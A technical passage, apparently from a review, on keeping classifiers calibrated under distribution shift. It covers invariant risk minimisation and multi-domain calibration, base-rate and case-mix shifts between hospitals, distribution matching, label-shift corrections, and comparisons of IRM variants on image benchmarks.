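Wald and colleagues replace the requirement on log-odds with multi-domain calibration itself. Their first result is that a single function can calibrate an invariant classifier f in all training environments. To see why, let g(a) be the rate of positives among cases with output a, which is the same in every training environment because f is invariant. Replacing every output a with g(a) calibrates the classifier in all these environments. The replacement can't increase the squared error in any of them, because the best single prediction for a group under squared error is the group's mean. Conversely, if f is calibrated in every training environment, the rate of positives among cases with output a is a in all of them, so f is invariant.

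In the two-bit problem, the only predictors calibrated in both training environments are the one that uses the shape alone and the one that predicts 50% for every case. Both stay calibrated when the reliability of the colour drops to 10%. Wald and colleagues state the general reason, which is that a predictor calibrated in several environments is also calibrated under any linear combination of their distributions. Calibration at an output a means that Y − a averages zero over the cases with that output, and a weighted sum of zeros is zero. The weights may be negative as long as the result is a genuine distribution. The Colored MNIST test environment is eight times the 80% environment minus seven times the 90% environment, because 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. The two training environments therefore determine the test distribution, even though 10% is far outside their range.

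In practice, environments seldom differ in only one way. Wald and colleagues' theorem on linear classifiers and Gaussian features allows more varied differences. The classifier converts a weighted sum z of the features into a probability. Within each class, d of the features are unstable, meaning that their mean and covariance vary between environments, and the other features have the same distribution in every environment.

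Within each class, z is itself Gaussian. Write its mean in environment i as m_i for positives and −m_i for negatives, and its variance as v_i. With a fixed base rate η, the true log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid z)}{P(Y=0\mid z)} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} + \frac{2m_i}{v_i}\,z .$$

A classifier that is calibrated in every environment must give the same log-odds for the same z, so m_i/v_i must be equal across environments. This holds if the unstable features have zero weight, because m_i and v_i then do not depend on i. Otherwise, each environment adds a different quadratic equation that the weights must satisfy. With d unstable features and more than 2d environments, only zero weights on those features satisfy all the equations, unless the environments are related in a special way that has probability zero when their covariances vary freely. For ten unstable features, this guarantee would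 require at least 21 training hospitals.

The theorem applies to infinitely large samples and assumes no hidden variables. Wald and colleagues treat it as motivation for their methods, not as a full justification. They also analyse a regression problem in which the distribution of the outcome's causes changes between environments. There, too, a model calibrated in enough environments gives zero weight to the unstable features and the correct weights to the causes.

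### A colour-based solution with no penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that restricting w to linear functions might allow predictors that are not invariant, and left open whether any would remain once the rest of the objective was applied. Kamath and colleagues found some that do, in the same two-bit problem but with shapes that match the label more often. They mainly study squared error, but report a similar failure for log loss when the shape matches the label 95% of the time and the colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other.

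Three predictors matter in the log-loss case. The second row of the table comes from setting the penalty to zero in both training environments, which gives two equations for the two probabilities.

| Predictor | Probability of shape's class, colour agrees | Probability of shape's class, colour disagrees | Training log loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.1% | 77.0% | 0.142 | 0.236 |
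| IRMv1 with very large λ | 99.3% | 71.2% | 0.144 | 0.287 |
| Shape only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.199 | 0 |

The IRMv1 solution depends on the colour even more than the ERM solution does. Its penalty is zero because its errors cancel. In the training environment with 80% reliable colours, it gives the shape's class a probability of 71.2% when the colour disagrees, against a true rate of 82.6%, and 99.3% when the colour agrees, against a true rate of 98.7%. The second error is much smaller, but it affects more than three times as many cases and is weighted by log-odds more than five times as large, so the two contributions cancel. The errors in the other training environment have the opposite signs and also cancel.

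The shape-only predictor also has zero penalty, but its training loss is higher, so IRMv1 selects the colour-based one. All three predictors give the label indicated by the shape and are right in 95% of test cases, but their calibration errors range from 0 to 0.287.

More environments do not help. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments of this family already determine which predictors have zero penalty. In their main example, with squared error and shapes that are 90% reliable, the choice of predictor stays the same even after adding any number of training environments where the colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time. A larger λ doesn't help either, because it moves the solution smoothly from ERM towards the colour-based predictor. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports that, for squared error, the failure can occur whenever the shape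 disagrees with the label in less than 14.64% of cases. In the original Colored MNIST, the shape disagrees in 25% of cases, which is outside this range, and IRMv1 can find the shape-only predictor.

Multi-domain calibration rules out the colour-based solution because errors at different predictions cannot cancel. Wald and colleagues confirm this for CLOvE, a training penalty on calibration error in each environment. In the two-bit problem, the shape-only and constant predictors are the only ones with zero penalty.

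Sampling noise can also stop invariant training from using the shape. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the shape is 75% reliable and the colour is 90%, 80% and 70% reliable, then changed each figure by at most half a percentage point. With the original figures, a strict version of IRMv1 that requires a penalty of exactly zero finds the shape-only predictor. With the changed figures, it predicts 50% for every image, because no other predictor is exactly invariant. For comparison, a rate of 75% measured in 7,500 hospital patients has a standard error of half a percentage point. A finite penalty weight λ allows small deviations from invariance, but it must be large enough to remove the colour and small enough to keep the shape. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

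### Too few environments, or too flexible a model

The two-bit failure comes from the approximation, since the exact IRM problem has the right solution there. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that the exact problem can fail too. Their data are similar to those in Wald and colleagues' theorem, with Gaussian features whose class means are stable or unstable. For linear models, if there are more training environments than unstable features, the solution uses only stable features, apart from degenerate cases. Otherwise, if the class means of the unstable features are linearly independent across environments, the solution must use some unstable features.

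Suppose two hospitals each record two unstable features with a variance of 1. Among positive cases, the features average 2 and 1 at the first hospital and 1 and 2 at the second, with the signs reversed among negative cases. Each feature relates differently to the outcome at the two hospitals, but their sum averages 3 among positive cases at both. The sum therefore appears stable, and a model that includes it has a lower loss than one that does not. At a third hospital, the sum could have a very different average. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a combination for any number of environments up to the number of unstable features. They also give conditions under which a predictor that uses no stable features makes fewer training errors than the best invariant one.

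The log-odds this model assigns to the sum are correct at both hospitals, so checking calibration there would not reveal the problem. The model is calibrated in every training environment but can still be badly miscalibrated in a new one. This is consistent with Wald and colleagues' theorem, which requires more environments than the example has. In a special case with uncorrelated unstable features of equal variance, they show that calibration requires d + 2 environments, one more than IRM.

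For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a predictor that uses only stable features inside a set of balls and behaves like ERM outside them. Each ball is centred on the average of the unstable features in one training environment and is large enough to contain almost all of that environment's cases. The share of training cases outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of unstable features. With 1,000 such features, and balls whose radius is 22% greater than the typical distance from the centre, their bound on this share is about one in 37 trillion. Neither the IRM penalty nor a calibration test on any realistic sample could distinguish this predictor from the invariant one. But in a sufficiently different environment, nearly every case lies outside the balls. If the unstable relations are also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong on more than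 about 97.5% of cases.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to several alternatives to IRM, including a penalty on the variance of the losses like the one in VREx. The non-linear result proves that a bad solution with an excellent training score exists, but not that ordinary training of a neural network would reach it. The solution is also rather contrived, since it switches its behaviour at the edge of the training data.

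Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a more favourable result. They consider all environments in which a certain part of the input has a fixed relation to the outcome, and show that solving the exact IRM problem minimises the worst-case loss over these environments, for both cross-entropy and squared error. They do not assume linearity or Gaussian data. The training data must cover the whole range of this stable part of the input, the feature space must have more dimensions than the stable part, and for cross-entropy the stable part must never determine the outcome with certainty. Most importantly, every feature that is invariant across the training environments must be invariant across all environments. That condition fails in the two-hospital example, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave open when it holds in their general setting.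 They also do not analyse IRMv1, the version that people train in practice.

The condition on the feature space also matters. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two invariant predictors, each based on a different input, in which exact IRM chooses the one that does worse in some unseen environments. Both predictors are calibrated in every environment, so this choice makes the predictions less sharp but leaves them calibrated.

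### Neural networks on the coloured images

A network trained on the images must also learn to recognise digits, and it may not reach the best solution of its objective. ERM still behaves much as calculated for the two-bit problem. Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of three methods (ERM, IRMv1 and CLOvE) and, for each method, picked the one with the lowest validation error in the training environments. The ERM network had an accuracy of 85.4% in those environments and 11.0% in the test environment, compared with the calculated 85% and 10%.

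The results for IRMv1 are harder to interpret because they depend on how researchers choose its settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment chose IRMv1's settings by accuracy on all environments, including the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. They repeated the comparison using squared error and 100 random settings for each method. On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRMv1 network with the best training objective did notably worse at test than a constant prediction, so a developer without test labels would not have found the networks that did well. When the shape was 90% reliable and the colour 80% and 75%, the two methods did about equally well. IRMv1's disadvantage became more visible in a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

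Yoshida and Naganuma measured calibration directly in networks trained on Colored MNIST with ERM, IRMv1 and four other variants of IRM, using many combinations of settings. They compared each network's calibration error in the training environments with its error in the test environment. The ERM networks were worse calibrated at test than in training, which they attribute to overfitting and overconfidence. The ERM calculation suggests an additional cause, because even a model that fits the pooled frequencies perfectly has an ECE of 0.641 at test. The IRMv1 networks had similar errors in training and at test, and these errors were lower than ERM's. The results were similar for top-label ECE, adaptive calibration error and log loss.

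They also varied the weight of the IRMv1 penalty, λ, from 1 to 10,000, and calibration at test improved as λ rose. This fits the two-bit problem, where the shape-only model has the better objective only when λ is above 62. The improvement is the most direct evidence from Colored MNIST that the penalty itself improves the probabilities, because the method and the data stay the same while λ changes.

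However, Yoshida and Naganuma selected their Colored MNIST models by accuracy in the test environment. They considered this necessary because, for every variant they tried, test accuracy rose only as training accuracy fell. Selecting by training accuracy would favour networks that rely on colour. A hospital that has not yet collected outcomes could not select a model by test accuracy.

Training accuracy also fell further than the shape-only solution requires. That solution has an accuracy of 75% in both training and test, but an IRMv1 network's training and test accuracy curves were roughly mirror images around 50%. Some of the networks may therefore have moved towards vaguer predictions without learning much about the shape. Even a constant prediction of 50% has a log loss of only 0.693, half the ERM solution's test loss of 1.381. The accuracy of the same networks is needed to tell how much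 of the improvement in calibration and log loss came from recognising the digit.

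## A hospital with a different patient mix or rate of disease

In Colored MNIST, half the images belong to each class in every environment, and only the relationship between colour and class changes. Real hospitals also differ in how common a disease is and in who their patients are. These differences can make a model's probabilities miscalibrated even when none of its features is misleading.

### One symptom and two base rates

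Suppose that, at every hospital, 81% of patients with a disease and 21% of patients without it have a certain symptom. All the training hospitals have a base rate of 10%. Among 1,000 of their patients, 81 have the disease and the symptom, and 189 have only the symptom. The risk is 81/270 = 30% for patients with the symptom and 19/730 = 2.6% for the others. A model that predicts these two numbers is calibrated at every training hospital.

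The new hospital has a base rate of 20%. Among 1,000 patients, 162 now have the disease and the symptom, and 168 have only the symptom, so the risk with the symptom is 162/330 = 49%. Without the symptom it is 5.7%. By Bayes' rule, the higher base rate multiplies the odds by 2.25:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times\frac{0.20/0.80}{0.10/0.90} = 0.429 \times 2.25 = 0.964,$$

and odds of 0.964 are a probability of 49%. The model predicts 116 cases per 1,000 patients at the new hospital, where there are 200. Its AUROC is 0.80 at both base rates.

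Invariant training would not prevent this error. Suppose the records also contain technicians' marks whose relation to the disease varies between the training hospitals. An ideal invariant method would ignore the marks and predict 30% and 2.6% from the symptom. ERM might use the marks as well. If the marks relate to the disease at the new hospital as they did in the pooled training data, a predicted 30% from ERM also corresponds to a true rate of 49%. Otherwise, the marks are a second source of error for ERM.

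Invariant methods have a harder task when the training hospitals have different base rates. If the base rate is 10% at one hospital and 20% at another, the symptom implies a risk of 30% at the first and 49% at the second, so it counts as an unstable feature. A constant prediction is not invariant either, because the base rates differ. The higher base rate multiplies the odds of disease by 2.25, which changes every risk except 0% and 100%, so only a model that separates sick from healthy patients perfectly could be calibrated at both hospitals.

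The theory of Wald and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the environment has no direct effect on the outcome. In the example, the hospital does have such an effect, perhaps because doctors refer suspected cases there. A higher base rate does not always violate the assumption. If a hospital has more lung cancer only because more of its patients smoke, and the model uses smoking as a feature, each patient's predicted risk is still correct.

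*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) links this distinction to whether a model is used for prognosis or diagnosis. Prognosis usually predicts from causes, such as using age and cholesterol to predict a future heart attack. Diagnosis usually predicts from effects, such as using chest pain to detect a current one. If two hospitals differ only in the distribution of the causes, a prognostic model that gives every patient the correct risk stays calibrated, but its AUROC can change. In diagnosis the disease is the cause, so the same kind of difference changes the disease rate, and the model loses its calibration but keeps its AUROC. In one simulation, a diagnostic model is moved from a base rate of 20% to one of 50%, and patients with a predicted risk of 20% then have a true rate of 50%.

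Evidence from real models is limited. Van Amsterdam examined 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data contained no measure of calibration.

Using only causes of the outcome as features would avoid the problem, but this is often impossible in diagnosis. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that when the outcome causes all the features, none of them is a cause of the outcome. Even when causes are available, effects can be worth keeping. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) construct a problem in which a classifier based on ten causes is wrong 20% of the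 time in every environment, while one based on a stable effect of the outcome is wrong 3% to 5% of the time. The base rate in their problem stays between 47% and 50%, so predictions based on the stable effect would need little correction.

### A different mix of patients

A model stays calibrated under covariate shift if its predicted probabilities are correct for every kind of patient. ERM learns such a model if the model family contains the true relation, there are enough data, and the training patients include every kind that the new hospital sees. IRM reaches the same solution because the full set of features is already invariant.

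The IRM penalty might still increase the amount of data needed. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare the two methods for squared error and a finite set of |H| candidate models that includes the true one. With probability 1 − δ, ERM comes within ν of the lowest possible loss if the number of training cases exceeds

$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\,\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta},$$

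where L is an upper limit on the loss. For a version of IRM that tolerates a small penalty, the 2 becomes a 4. There is also a second minimum for the sample size, which doesn't grow with the number of candidates. For a million candidates and δ = 5%, changing the 2 to a 4 raises the requirement by only 4%. These sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the result does not prove that the two methods perform equally well on a given dataset.

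Ahuja and colleagues also compared IRM with empirical risk minimisation on a covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST. They coloured the digits at random and then selected images so that the colour matched the class as often as in the original problem. The labels had no errors, so the colour added no information about the class once the shape was known. With training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 images, neither method had a clear advantage in test error. IRM had a lower test error in three other versions, where the relation between image and label changed. Ahuja and colleagues did not report calibration.

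Under covariate shift, removing features to achieve invariance can make calibration worse. Suppose the risk of death depends on age and a blood marker. The risk is 2% for younger patients without the marker, 10% for younger patients with it, 10% for older patients without it and 30% for older patients with it. Half of each age group has the marker. The training data come from two hospitals of equal size, where older patients make up 40% and 60% of patients respectively. An ERM model that uses both features learns the correct risks and stays calibrated at any mix of ages.

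A method that requires features to have the same distribution at both hospitals cannot keep age as a feature. The best predictions from the marker alone are 6% for patients without the marker and 20% for patients with it. At a third hospital, where 80% of patients are older, the true rates are higher, at 8.4% and 26%. Van Amsterdam mentions the same risk of miscalibration when a model leaves out any variable whose distribution then shifts.

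Exact IRM would keep age, because the risk given the marker alone differs between the two training hospitals (5.2% and 6.8% for patients without it). VREx might drop age, because it penalises differences in loss between hospitals. The correct model has a log loss of 0.314 at the hospital with younger patients and 0.365 at the one with older patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict.

### Forcing features to match

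Distribution matching adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for each pair of environments:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{e<e'} D(\Phi_e,\Phi_{e'}).$$

Here Φ_e is the distribution of the internal features in environment e, and D is a measure of the distance between two such distributions. The common methods differ mainly in D:

- CORAL compares the covariance matrices C of the d features, with D = ‖C_e − C_e′‖² / 4d², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Differences that leave the covariances unchanged incur no penalty.
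- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k, such as one that decays with the squared distance between two cases. D is the average similarity within the first environment, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. With a Gaussian k, D is zero only if the two distributions are identical.
- Adversarial learning trains a second network, the discriminator, to work out which environment a case came from.

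The adversarial objective is a game between the two networks:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\,\max_{d}\; \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \;-\; \lambda\, E\big[-\log d_E(\Phi(X))\big].$$

Here d_E is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct environment. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its loss and the features to increase that loss. If the features no longer help identify the environment, the discriminator does no better than guessing.

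All three methods compare the features of all patients together, which *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) calls marginal invariance. Conditional invariance requires the features of sick patients to have the same distribution at every hospital, and likewise for healthy patients. The symptom in the first example meets the conditional requirement but not the marginal one, because 27% of patients have it when the base rate is 10% and 33% have it when the base rate is 20%. Marginal matching therefore penalises a useful symptom because it is more common where the disease is more common.

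Matching the distribution of a model's internal features across hospitals reduces accuracy when the hospitals have different rates of disease. Suppose a scan identifies the disease perfectly, and the base rates at two hospitals are 10% and 20%. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them labels the same share r of patients as sick at both. Its error rate is at least |r − 0.10| at the first hospital and |r − 0.20| at the second, and these add up to at least 0.10. Without matching, both error rates could be zero. Calibration gets worse too, because the average prediction must be the same at both hospitals. An average of 15% would be 5 points too high at the first hospital and 5 points too low at the second.

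Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general bound, which also covers imperfect matching. Write ε₁ and ε₂ for the error rates in two environments, and d_JS for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the outcomes differ at least as much as the features do, then

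$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_1,Y_2) - d_{JS}(\Phi_1,\Phi_2)\Big)^2 .$$

Matching the features more closely shrinks the second distance and so raises the lower bound on the error. For base rates of 10% and 20% and perfectly matched features, the bound is only 0.007, far below the 0.10 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not always tight.

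Matching distributions can fail even when base rates are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. In one environment it is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the upper half of the values is positive. In the other it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the lower half is positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every case correctly. Adding 1 to the first set of values and subtracting 1 from the second makes the two distributions identical, both spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each value is then positive in one environment and negative in the other, so any classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to 1.

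In their experiments with adversarial matching between collections of digit images, accuracy on the target collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while training accuracy on the source collection kept rising. The decline fits the theory because the digits' frequencies differed between collections, but the images also differed in style, which could have contributed.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls marginal matching fundamentally flawed when base rates differ and argues for matching within classes. Matching within classes would keep the symptom as a predictor in the first example, but the model would still predict 30% where the true rate is 49%. Correcting the remaining error, the factor of 2.25 in the odds, requires information about the new hospital.

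### Corrections that use the new hospital's data

A hospital that knows its base rate can apply the factor directly. Ziegler and Czyż (2019), in *Unsupervised Recalibration*, give the rule for any number of classes. The hospital multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new rate to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a 30% prediction, this gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for disease and 0.7 × 0.889 = 0.622 for no disease, which rescale to a 49% probability of disease. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment for clinical scores. Developers can also retrain the model with these ratios as weights on the training cases.

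The rule assumes that predictions are calibrated on the training data and that positive and negative cases each look the same as before. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical image tasks. They resampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Temperature scaling was not enough, because it leaves a prediction of 50% at 50%, whereas multiplying the odds by 2.25 raises it to 69%. Adding a constant for each class and weighting by the new base rates kept the calibration error close to zero, even when the assumed rates were slightly wrong. Resampling leaves the images within each class unchanged, so the test conditions were ideal for this correction.

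The same correction makes predictions worse when the base rate has changed because of the patient mix. In the example with age and the marker, the death rate is 13% in training and 17.2% at the third hospital. The ERM model with both features needs no correction there, and applying one would turn a correct prediction of 30% into 37%. A hospital can't tell from the two base rates alone whether the patient mix caused the change.

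If the new base rate is unknown, the average prediction is a poor estimate of it. In the first example the average is 11.6%, while the true rate is 20%. Ziegler and Czyż prove that, for two classes and a model calibrated on its training data, the average always understates the change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the model's known error rates instead. The symptom occurs in 81% of sick patients, 21% of healthy ones and 33% of all patients at the new hospital, so the base rate π must satisfy

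$$0.33 = 0.81\,\pi + 0.21\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{0.33-0.21}{0.60} = 0.20 .$$

This method does not need a calibrated model. It requires that positive and negative cases each look the same as before, that the training data include every class found at the new hospital, and that the classifier's outputs distinguish the classes. Sampling noise can be large because the calculation divides it by 0.60. With 500 unlabelled patients, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 27%, even if the figures of 81% and 21% were exact.

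Expectation maximisation (EM) is an alternative that uses the full probabilities. It corrects every prediction for the current estimate of the base rate, averages the corrected predictions to get the next estimate, and repeats. In the example, the estimates are 11.6%, 13.2%, 14.5% and so on up to 20%. EM needs calibrated predictions. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that EM outperformed two methods based on error rates after suitable calibration on the training distribution. According to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), EM does worse than the method of Lipton and colleagues when applied naively.

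Ziegler and Czyż divide the predictions into bins and look for the base rate that best explains the number of cases in each. They tested this on photographs of insects, of which 11% showed beetles and the rest butterflies. The classifier's average predicted probability of a beetle was 23% to 27%, and the method's estimate of the base rate was at most 17%. That was still too high, but the correction reduced the reliability term of the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.001 for the largest images.

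None of these methods can distinguish a higher base rate from a change in how strongly the symptom indicates disease. Suppose the disease still affects 10% of patients at the new hospital, but a harmless cold gives the symptom to 33% of healthy patients instead of 21%. The symptom is then present in 37.8% of all patients, and the equation above gives a base rate of 28%. The table compares this case with the original example. Its last column relates to a correction, described later, that uses labels from the new hospital.

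| Change at the new hospital | Patients | Original prediction | True risk | Corrected without labels | Intercept refitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 20% | With symptom | 30% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Base rate 20% | Without symptom | 2.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Cold going round | With symptom | 30% | 21% | 60% | 23% |
| Cold going round | Without symptom | 2.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% | 1.9% |

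A difference in definitions can also go unnoticed. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes tumour data in which one of the model's classes could not occur under the new site's annotation standard. The label-free methods it tested did not detect this, so the information had to come from the site's documentation.

Correcting for the base rate also leaves other calibration errors in place. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, simulated base-rate shifts for Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a given list of options. EM lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two text datasets where the model was worst calibrated before the shift, and made no significant difference on three others. Recalibration with labelled data from before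 the shift reduced the error much further.

With some labelled patients from the new hospital, developers can refit the model's intercept. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, add one constant b to the log-odds of every prediction and choose it so that the average prediction equals the observed rate:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma\big(\mathrm{logit}\,p_i + b\big) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i .$$

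In the first example b is log 2.25 = 0.81, which gives the same result as the base-rate formula. Fitting b does not require a pure base-rate shift, but a single constant corrects every prediction only if all the log-odds are wrong by the same amount. That is nearly true of the model that lost its age feature, where b = 0.35 gives 8.3% and 26.1% against true rates of 8.4% and 26%. When a cold is going round, the errors differ between patients, so refitting the intercept improves the prediction for patients with the symptom and worsens it for the others. Refitting the slope as well would help, but according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), calibration updates cannot repair a change in the underlying concept.

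With 500 labelled patients, the 95% interval for the base rate is about ±3.5 percentage points, half as wide as with 500 unlabelled patients. But labels can take a long time to arrive. For example, Li and colleagues studied lung cancer patients whose outcome was defined at two years, and about 23% had the event. After the intercept correction, a triage rule sent fewer patients to a doctor for review, partly because it cleared some patients who went on to have the event. A stricter rule, with a separate threshold for patients with the event, sent nearly everyone to review because the labelled sample contained too few events.

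## Variants of invariant risk minimisation on image benchmarks

Some image benchmarks test whether a method works in an unfamiliar environment, for example by training a model on photographs, cartoons and sketches and then having it classify paintings. This shift differs from the one in Colored MNIST, where the test environment reverses a relation that held in training, and from the kind that a base-rate correction assumes, where each class looks the same as before. Two studies have measured how well several versions of IRM are calibrated on such benchmarks.

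### Rotated digits, art styles and photo collections

Rotated MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. Yoshida and Naganuma trained on digits rotated by 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees and tested on upright ones. PACS contains 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes, and they tested on the paintings. VLCS combines 10,729 images in five classes from four collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007), and they tested on VOC2007. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes the shifts in VLCS as subtle because most of its images are real photos. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) attributes the shifts mainly to changes in background and viewpoint.

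In Colored MNIST, both colours occur in every environment and only their relation to the label changes. In these three datasets, the test environment contains kinds of images that were absent or rare in training, which Yoshida and Naganuma classify as diversity shift. This is a covariate shift if a picture of a dog is labelled a dog in every style. ERM stays calibrated under covariate shift if the training data include every kind of case, but PACS has no paintings in its training data, so whether the predicted probabilities for paintings are right depends on how the network generalises. The training and test data also conflict less than in Colored MNIST. Yoshida and Naganuma found that test accuracy rose with training accuracy for every method on these datasets, whereas on Colored MNIST it fell.

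### What each variant adds

IRMv1 adds a squared gradient for each environment to the ordinary loss. Information-bottleneck IRM (IB-IRM) takes the whole IRMv1 objective and adds the variance of the features, with a weight γ:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; L_{\mathrm{IRMv1}}(\Phi) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi).$$

The variance penalty is meant to limit the information that the features carry about the image, so that the model discards what it does not need, such as the background. Information is measured as entropy, and reducing the features' variance lowers the maximum entropy they can have. But the penalty can also change the probabilities directly. If Φ is the log-odds of the prediction, as in IRMv1, its variance is 4.8 when the model predicts 90% for half the cases and 10% for the other half. With predictions of 80% and 20%, the variance is 1.9. The penalty therefore favours less confident predictions,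 whether or not the features behind them are stable.

Bayesian IRM is designed to reduce overfitting on small training sets. It averages the IRMv1 penalty over several plausible sets of parameter values instead of computing it for only one. Yoshida and Naganuma drew five sets each time by adding Gaussian noise to the model's parameters.

IRM Game drops the restriction to a linear classifier. Each of the m training environments has its own classifier w_e, and the model predicts with their average:

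$$\bar w = \frac1m \sum_{e} w_e .$$

Training adjusts each w_e to lower the loss of the averaged model in environment e while the other classifiers stay fixed. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no change to a single w_e would lower the loss in its environment.

Pareto IRM (PAIR) combines IRMv1 with VREx, whose objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\Phi),\dots,R_m(\Phi)\}\big).$$

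The variance is usually small. It is 0.00065 for the two hospitals in the example with age and the blood marker, whose log losses are 0.314 and 0.365, so β has to be in the hundreds to have much effect. PAIR treats the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the VREx penalty as three separate objectives. It looks for a model where none of them can improve without another getting worse, and in practice minimises a weighted average of the three.

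### Calibration at similar accuracy

Because a model's accuracy affects its calibration, Yoshida and Naganuma tried to compare the methods at equal accuracy. They stopped training once a model reached a threshold accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, and chose the threshold that made the methods' test accuracies most similar. They trained each method with three random seeds, computed top-label ECE in every environment, including the test environment, and calculated the variance of ECE across environments. ECE is in percentage points in the table, so its variance is in squared percentage points. The ± figures show the spread over seeds.

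| Method | Rotated MNIST | PACS | VLCS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.21 ± 0.97 | 19.86 ± 17.38 | 17.97 ± 2.51 | 13.35 |
| IRMv1 | 3.61 ± 1.73 | 23.62 ± 1.77 | 65.99 ± 5.82 | 31.07 |
| IB-IRM | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 22.10 ± 6.39 | 5.80 ± 3.41 | 9.36 |
| Bayesian IRM | 1.85 ± 0.49 | 45.78 ± 14.01 | 12.84 ± 5.57 | 20.16 |
| IRM Game | 4.37 ± 1.79 | 16.73 ± 6.05 | 6.49 ± 2.46 | 9.22 |
| PAIR | 11.17 ± 3.04 | 6.19 ± 7.49 | 33.50 ± 19.74 | 16.95 |

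IRMv1 has more than twice the average variance of ERM, and only IB-IRM and IRM Game have a lower average than ERM. The ranking depends heavily on the dataset. PAIR is the most consistent method on PACS and the least consistent on Rotated MNIST, while Bayesian IRM beats ERM on two datasets and comes last on the third. IRMv1's high average comes mostly from VLCS, since on the other two datasets it averages 13.6, against 11.0 for ERM.

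If the ± figures are standard deviations, ERM's mean on PACS has a standard error of about 10, which is too large to distinguish ERM from IRMv1, IB-IRM or IRM Game on that dataset. Yoshida and Naganuma credit IB-IRM with the smallest average variance, although IRM Game's is lower by 0.14. The spread of 27.59 they print for IRM Game's average is presumably a misprint, because it is the sum of the method's three dataset values. The mean of its three spreads is 3.4. For adaptive calibration error, IB-IRM's average variance is lower than IRM Game's, at 8.90 against 10.10.

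The calibration error in the test environment itself is easier to interpret.

| Method | Test ECE, Rotated MNIST | Test ECE, PACS | Test ECE, VLCS | Average test ECE | Average test accuracy | Average test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5.01 | 13.05 | 12.55 | 10.20 | 77.4% | 0.82 |
| IRMv1 | 5.74 | 12.97 | 22.79 | 13.83 | 78.1% | 1.02 |
| IB-IRM | 2.40 | 11.98 | 7.97 | 7.45 | 76.8% | 0.74 |
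| Bayesian IRM | 4.45 | 18.61 | 9.94 | 11.00 | 75.0% | 0.89 |
| IRM Game | 6.71 | 12.16 | 8.78 | 9.22 | 76.7% | 0.83 |
| PAIR | 9.55 | 7.03 | 17.79 | 11.45 | 75.5% | 0.89 |

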